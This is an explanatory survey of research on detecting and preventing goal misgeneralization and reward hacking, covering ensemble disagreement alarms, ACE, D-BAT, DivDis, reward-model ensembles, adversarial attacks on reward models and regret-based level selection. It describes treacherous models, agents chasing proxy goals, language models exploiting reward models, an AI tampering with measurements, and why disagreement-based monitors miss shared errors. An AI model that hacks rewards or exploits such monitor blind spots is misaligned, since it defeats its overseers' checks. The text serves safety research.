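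Koen Holtman raised a concern about the choice of α. If there are 10 billion equally probable models and α is 0.0001, the agent keeps only 10,000 of them, so the true one is almost certainly missing and those it keeps could all betray at once. Cohen proposed making α smaller. At α = 10⁻¹¹ the agent keeps every model at the start, and the theorem gives a 90% chance that the true one always stays. But the limit on requests grows with 1/α³, so strengthening the safety guarantee this way greatly weakens the limit on how often the agent asks.

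Evan Hubinger first objected that the proof assumes a perfectly Bayesian agent, which training can't guarantee. Rohin Shah pointed out that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which selects among models that may themselves be treacherous. Hubinger withdrew the objection but kept a related one, that gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, finds one model that is easy to reach and doesn't keep track of all the plausible ones.

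Kosoy suggested training a population of networks from different starting weights and checking whether they agree. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and more so as they get larger. Vlad Mikulik raised the same worry about correlated errors. Cohen agreed that an ensemble of networks may have correlated errors, but said the solution was only for idealized Bayesian reasoning. The proof relies on error bounds, which Cohen said neural networks don't have.

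In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter examine six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction, including ones from Christiano and from Hubinger and colleagues, and explain why they think each fails.

### Why the theorems don't cover trained ensembles

The Bayesian theorems guarantee that at least one model, the true one, assigns zero probability to any action the demonstrator would never take. Under the minimum rule, this blocks the action even if every other model assigns it a high probability. An ensemble of trained networks may not include a model that rules the action out.

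Even an ensemble much better than anyone can train would often lack the true model. Suppose each network were an independent draw from the correct posterior, and the true model had a posterior probability of 10%. Five networks would include the true model 41% of the time, and ten would include it 65% of the time. A 99% chance would require 44 networks. Real networks are less independent, so additional members may contribute less.

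An agent can still apply the minimum rule to an ensemble. In the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, suppose that four of five networks gave probability one to turning towards the gem and the fifth gave probability one to turning towards the line. The lowest probability for each direction would be zero, so the agent would always ask at that junction. If all five gave probability one to turning towards the gem, it would never ask. A single network that disagrees can make the agent ask, but only the assumption that the truth is among the models guarantees that there is one when the others are wrong.

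## Can disagreement show that a learned objective is outside its support?

In the CoinRun levels with moved coins, a useful alarm would go off where training had left the agent's goal open. Anyone who uses ensemble disagreement as that alarm relies on five premises:

1. Several objectives fit the training data equally well.
2. The ensemble's members have learned different ones.
3. In the new context, these objectives call for different actions.
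4. The disagreement is large enough to cross the alarm's threshold.
5. The alarm comes before the harm.

If one of them fails, disagreement may rise too late or not at all. Even when it rises in time, it doesn't identify the cause, because ensemble members that share a goal can still disagree about which corridor leads to it.

The first premise holds in CoinRun by construction, since going right and getting the coin earned the same reward in every training level. For most training sets, it probably holds for at least one pair of objectives. The other four premises are harder to satisfy.

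### Members that share the wrong goal

Suppose each member of a CoinRun ensemble independently learns "go right" with probability 0.95 and "get the coin" with probability 0.05. The chance that all five members of an ensemble learn "go right" is 0.95⁵, or 77%:

| Members | All go right | One seeks the coin | Two or more seek the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 20% | 2% |
| 10 | 60% | 32% | 9% |

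If every member of an ensemble has learned to move to the right rather than reach the coin, the members will agree as the agent runs past the coin, and all of them will be wrong. The ensemble would need 90 members to reduce the chance of this to 1%.

Independence is also a generous assumption. The figure of 0.95 might instead mean that the designers are 95% sure that this network and these levels always lead to "go right". In that case, there is a 95% chance that all the members share the wrong goal, whether there are five of them or 500.

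An experiment with coloured digits suggests that separately trained networks can all learn the same shortcut. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour identified them as reliably as their shape did, then tested the networks on randomly coloured digits. Average accuracy was 12.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, and guessing would score about 10%. The networks had apparently all learned colour, so an ensemble of them would mostly have agreed on the wrong digit. But members with a common shortcut don't always agree. In the digit experiments by Wimmer and colleagues, members of ensembles trained with a strong colour clue contradicted one another on an unfamiliar digit.

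### Goals that call for the same action

Now suppose that one of the five members does seek the coin, which lies on a ledge 30 steps into the level. Until the agent gets near the ledge, both goals require moving right, so all five members choose the same action. Their disagreement is zero, and no threshold could trigger an alarm. At the ledge, one member chooses to jump up and the other four choose to keep running. If the agent follows the majority and the coin disappears from view, a coin-seeking member without memory can no longer act on the coin's position, and the ensemble agrees again.

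An alarm based on actions can therefore go off only during the few steps when the goals conflict. The earlier agreement does no harm by itself, since a competent agent with the right goal would have made the same moves. But the first warning may come at the step where the agent has to choose. That is too late for a person to react unless the agent can stop and wait, which it can't do in the middle of a jump.

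Value estimates could differ sooner. If the coin is 10 steps away and the end of the level is 50 steps away, a member that predicts reward at the coin would discount it over fewer steps than a member that predicts reward at the end. With the usual Procgen discount factor of 0.999, however, their estimates would be 0.99 and 0.95, and ordinary errors could easily hide the difference. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimates would be 0.90 and 0.61.

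### More members can weaken the signal

A larger ensemble is more likely to include at least one member that seeks the coin, but a single differing member produces less disagreement. When all members are confident and one differs from the rest, disagreement is 0.72 bits in an ensemble of five and 0.47 bits in an ensemble of ten.

Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.5 bits. The five-member ensemble triggers the alarm if it has at least one coin-seeker, which has a 23% chance of happening. The ten-member ensemble needs at least two, which has only a 9% chance, so doubling the ensemble makes the alarm less likely to go off. A lower threshold would fix this but cause more false alarms at junctions where both routes are equally good. The rule of asking whenever members' lowest action probabilities leave a gap avoids this dilution, because a single confident dissenter triggers a request in an ensemble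 of any size.

### ACE: two reward hypotheses for CoinRun

Instead of hoping that the members learn different goals, designers can train them to differ. Armstrong and colleagues did this in CoinRun with ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, which looks for several explanations of the same training rewards. Their agent learned in these steps:

1. It trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right end, and recorded which situations earned a reward. Each record contained the last two images and a bar showing the action.
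2. It explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly moving right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. It received no reward information there.
3. ACE compared these images with the recorded rewards and produced two hypotheses about the reward. One rewarded reaching the right end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
4. A person looked at one high-scoring image for each hypothesis and chose the coin.
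5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

The researchers also trained a "prudent" agent that skipped the human choice and maximized the average of the two hypotheses. They tested each agent on 50,000 other levels with moved coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that moves right at random | 55.50% |
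| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after the human choice | 71.70% |

The ACE agent beats the script by more than four times the standard agent's margin. It also turned back for the coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. But it missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the published results don't separate the levels where it died on the way to the coin from those where it didn't pursue the coin.

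The agent saw unlabelled images from the new kind of level and then practised there, so this isn't zero-shot transfer. Some of the improvement could come from that practice, which the standard agent didn't get. A fairer control would be an agent that practised on the same levels with "reach the right end" as its reward.

The experiment also didn't test an alarm. An alarm could score each new image under both reward hypotheses and give a warning when the scores differ, even if the agent's next action is the same under both. It would compare the goals directly, so it wouldn't depend on the third premise.

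### How much should hypotheses differ?

D-BAT and DivDis also train hypotheses to agree on labelled training data and disagree on unlabelled data from a different distribution. Both were developed for classifiers, and they differ mainly in how much disagreement they encourage.

D-BAT, the method in *Agree to Disagree*, trains one model normally and then a second one that has to fit the same labels while contradicting the first on the unlabelled data. With two classes, the penalty for agreement on an input is

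−ln( p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. If both models give 90% to class 1, the penalty is 1.71. If the second model gives class 1 only 10%, the penalty falls to 0.20. With unlabelled digits in random colours, the second model can no longer rely on colour, because it would then agree with the first. D-BAT raised accuracy on the coloured digits from 12.3% to 90.2%. For a harder pair of cues, a digit next to a photograph of a car or truck, it raised accuracy from 50% to 73%, but only to 58% when the unlabelled photographs showed other things, such as frogs and cats.

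DivDis (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022, *Diversify and Disambiguate*) trains several heads on one shared network and makes their predictions on the unlabelled data statistically independent. Lee and colleagues chose independence rather than disagreement because a head could contradict another on every input by reversing its answers, while still relying on the same feature.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of ACE for classifiers with a more flexible rule. Designers set a minimum share of the unlabelled inputs on which the heads should differ, and ACE trains the heads to disagree confidently on the inputs where they already come closest to disagreeing. For example, if one head gives "waterbird" 60% and another gives it 45%, the estimated chance that the first predicts "waterbird" and the second predicts "landbird"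 is 0.6 × 0.55 = 33%. If this is among the highest values in the dataset, training pushes the heads further apart on that picture.

Suppose there are 100 unlabelled bird pictures, half of waterbirds, and the bird contradicts the background in 10 of them. The three methods encourage different amounts of disagreement:

| Method | Pictures on which two hypotheses should differ |
|---|---|
| D-BAT | All 100 |
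| DivDis | About 50 |
| ACE with a minimum of 10% | At least 10 |

A bird classifier and a background classifier would differ on exactly 10, so the other two methods would encourage extra disagreement based on something else. In CoinRun, most images show neither the coin within reach nor the end of the level, so the two reward hypotheses should agree on most of them. ACE therefore suits CoinRun better than a method that requires disagreement everywhere.

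Daniels and colleagues tested the methods on six datasets in which they varied the true share of conflicting inputs. DivDis did best when the share was 50% and D-BAT did best when it was 100%, as expected. ACE with a minimum of 10% beat the other methods at a true share of 10%, but ACE with a minimum of 50% did poorly when the true share was lower. On the original Waterbirds dataset, where a few training pictures show birds against the wrong background, the choice mattered a great deal:

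| Method | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on backgrounds | Birds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, minimum 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

The worst group is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. Training used only the bird labels, but the best version of ACE also learned to identify backgrounds, an alternative explanation for those labels, with over 90% accuracy. D-BAT's low scores here may partly reflect the set-up, since Pagliardini and colleagues report 88.7% on birds.

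All three methods need unlabelled data that resemble the new situation. Designers who don't expect the coin to move may have no levels with a moved coin to show the agent. The data can also create a new shortcut. If every level with a moved coin had a purple background, a second hypothesis could fit the training rewards and then reverse the first hypothesis's answers whenever the background was purple. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this problem for D-BAT, and Daniels and colleagues report that ACE's hypotheses can also learn to disagree about unrelated features.

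### Choosing between the hypotheses

All of the hypotheses fit the training rewards, so those rewards can't show which one is right. In the CoinRun experiment, a person provided the missing information, a single bit, by choosing between two images.

DivDis can request labels for the inputs where its heads differ most, then keep the head that matches the most labels. In a task that combined digits with photographs, one label was enough to choose between two heads. Labels on the inputs where the heads differed most were more useful than labels on random ones. The reverse was true in CoinRun, where asking at random worked better than asking when the agent was uncertain about its action. One likely reason is that DivDis had trained its heads to differ about the relevant feature, whereas the weak CoinRun agent's action scores didn't depend on the coin.

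Labels help little if the hypotheses all rely on the same shortcut. Lee and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always matched during training. An ordinary ensemble of two networks had 34.8% accuracy on the worst group. Using labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%, while DivDis reached 82.4%. Labels can identify the right hypothesis only if it is among the candidates, and the guarantees for agents that ask a mentor have the same requirement.

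Lee and colleagues used heat maps to show which pixels each head relied on. One head used the digit and the other used the photograph, so a person who knew which was relevant could choose between the heads without a label from the new data.

Sometimes the structure of the problem shows which hypothesis is right. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on cases where an AI system might tamper with measurements to hide a bad outcome. In the trusted training data, "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" always agree. In the other data, they differ only when a bad outcome looks good, so the hypothesis that predicts a bad outcome must be right. On one of two datasets, ACE came within a percentage point of the best detector. On the other, it beat the simpler baselines but not the best method.

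The prudent agent avoids choosing between the goals, which works if it can satisfy both in one run. It might not be able to do that in the maze with the yellow gem and the red line. If reaching either object ended the episode, an agent that weighted both goals equally would go to the closer one.

### Reward models: when the objective is a network

Researchers usually have to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is used to train language models, the objective is a separate network, called the reward model, that they can query directly. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher. The language model is then trained to earn high scores, usually with a KL penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. Training can go wrong when the language model finds answers that the reward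 model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization.

An ensemble of reward models can disagree about an answer before the language model has learned to give it. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant way to estimate uncertainty in reward models. Not all of their disagreement is meaningful, however. The usual model of human preferences is

probability that people prefer answer 2 = σ( r(answer 2) − r(answer 1) )

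where σ converts any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters, so one reward model could score every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than another and still predict the same preferences. Researchers have to remove such offsets before they compare scores across models.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine five reward models. They took the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In this made-up example, the multiple is 0.5:

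| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Bad answer that fools all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the good one, while the two cautious rules don't. All three rules put the third answer first.

Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure the "true" quality of every answer. In best-of-n sampling, the system generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. With the cautious rules, they saw no overoptimization even at 12,500 answers per prompt. When they trained the language model with PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times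 as large, which made the answers noticeably worse.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Results were less encouraging when the preferences came from people. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they diverged on answers from a language model optimized for one of them. Two reward models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

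Pretraining also affected how much an ensemble helped. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of five separately pretrained models raised it to 90%. Differences introduced earlier in training therefore seem to produce more useful variety, though pretraining five models takes a lot of compute.

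Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to be helpful, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Models trained for factual accuracy instead learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the chances of making a mistake. All members of the ensemble rewarded these habits. The researchers suggest that optimization pushed the answers far from the training data, into regions where every reward model made the same error when extrapolating.

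Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement can't detect such an error. Suppose each judge's error is a shared part c plus an independent part u of its own. For J judges,

variance of the average judge's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u)

Here disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. If the shared and independent parts of the judges' error each have a variance of 1, the average score of five judges has an error variance of 1.2, and their expected disagreement is 0.8. With 100 judges, these become 1.01 and 0.99. As with averaged copies of a policy, adding judges reduces only the independent part of the error, and the shared part doesn't appear in the disagreement.

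Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the error that all the judges share. If every judge scores an answer 2 points too high, the scores are the same as if the answer were really 2 points better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a human label or a program that checks the answer. The same reasoning applies to the five CoinRun agents that all go right, because their actions would be the same if going right were the intended goal.

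Searching through more answers makes shared errors more harmful. The expected overestimate of the winner's quality is at most about √(2v · ln K) for K candidate answers and an average error with variance v, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. With v = 1, this limit is 2.9 points for 64 answers and 4.3 for 12,500.

Using evaluators from different model families doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports training a language model on maths problems with a reward averaged over four evaluators: the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

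### Using disagreement to find mistakes

Disagreement has produced stronger results as a way to search for bad answers. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to find answers that one reward model rates highly and a second rates poorly. Its reward was

score from model 1 − λ · score from model 2

with λ usually above 1, provided that model 1 rated the answer above its average for ordinary answers to that prompt. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models. It found that they gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

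Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each labelled as worse than an ordinary answer, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked. Language models could train on the improved reward model for three times as many steps without reward hacking.

In the same work, disagreement had a correlation of only −0.05 with true quality among ordinary answers, but −0.70 among the answers from the attack. The measure of disagreement subtracts model 2's score, and model 1 gave similar scores to both sets of answers, so much of the second correlation may simply mean that model 2 gave the bad answers lower scores. Even so, very large disagreements can point to real mistakes, while penalizing small ones during training would mostly add noise.

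The search can't find an answer that both models get wrong in the same way, so it doesn't remove the limit that Afrin and Shihab proved. It also depends on the answers the models score differently being bad. Bukharin and colleagues could label those answers without human help because the attack usually succeeded.

### Choosing levels that settle the goal

Designers can also attack the first premise, by making sure that only the intended objective fits the training data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this by choosing training levels according to regret:

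regret in a level = best possible return − the agent's return

Suppose a mouse has learned to go to the top-left corner of a maze, where the cheese lies in 99% of training levels. Ordinary training may leave this policy in place because it loses little reward on average. But an adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret will choose mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, and there the mouse loses nearly all the available reward. Minimax regret training looks for the policy that minimizes regret on the levels such an adversary picks.

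The researchers prove that if a policy comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, its expected return is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of the levels available to the adversary. A policy that loses a lot of reward by pursuing the proxy goal can't meet this condition. The designers don't need to know what the proxy goal is, because the adversary selects levels only by how much reward the policy loses.

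Real adversaries are imperfect, so the researchers tested two approximate methods. The first, PLR⊥, samples levels from the ordinary training mix, stores those with the highest estimated regret and replays them. The second, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. The comparison method, domain randomization, only draws levels from the mix.

The researchers used three maze games and varied the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. In the first game, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and the proxy goal is to collect more keys than it needs. Domain randomization needed about 10% of levels to distinguish the goals in the first and third games, and about 1% in the second. Every regret-based method succeeded in the first game with 1%. When given the exact best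 return for each level, ACCEL succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

That version of ACCEL relied on a separate program to solve each maze, which designers rarely have. A practical version has to estimate the best possible return from the highest return achieved so far. In the game with keys and chests, high returns in distinguishing levels were so rare that ACCEL underestimated the best possible return there. It then failed to select those levels and did worse than domain randomization.

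The adversary must also be able to find distinguishing levels. When the training mix contained none, the methods failed unless ACCEL's edits could create them. For example, an edit that moves the cheese away from the corner would create one. Designers therefore need a level generator that can produce the variation that matters, even if they don't know which variation that is.

The reward in those levels also has to be correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward signal for the intended goal and acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases. In the mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, for example, someone would first have to decide which object earns the reward. The adversary could then generate as many of these mazes as the agent needed, but if that person had chosen the wrong object, the mazes would train the agent just as effectively to pursue it.
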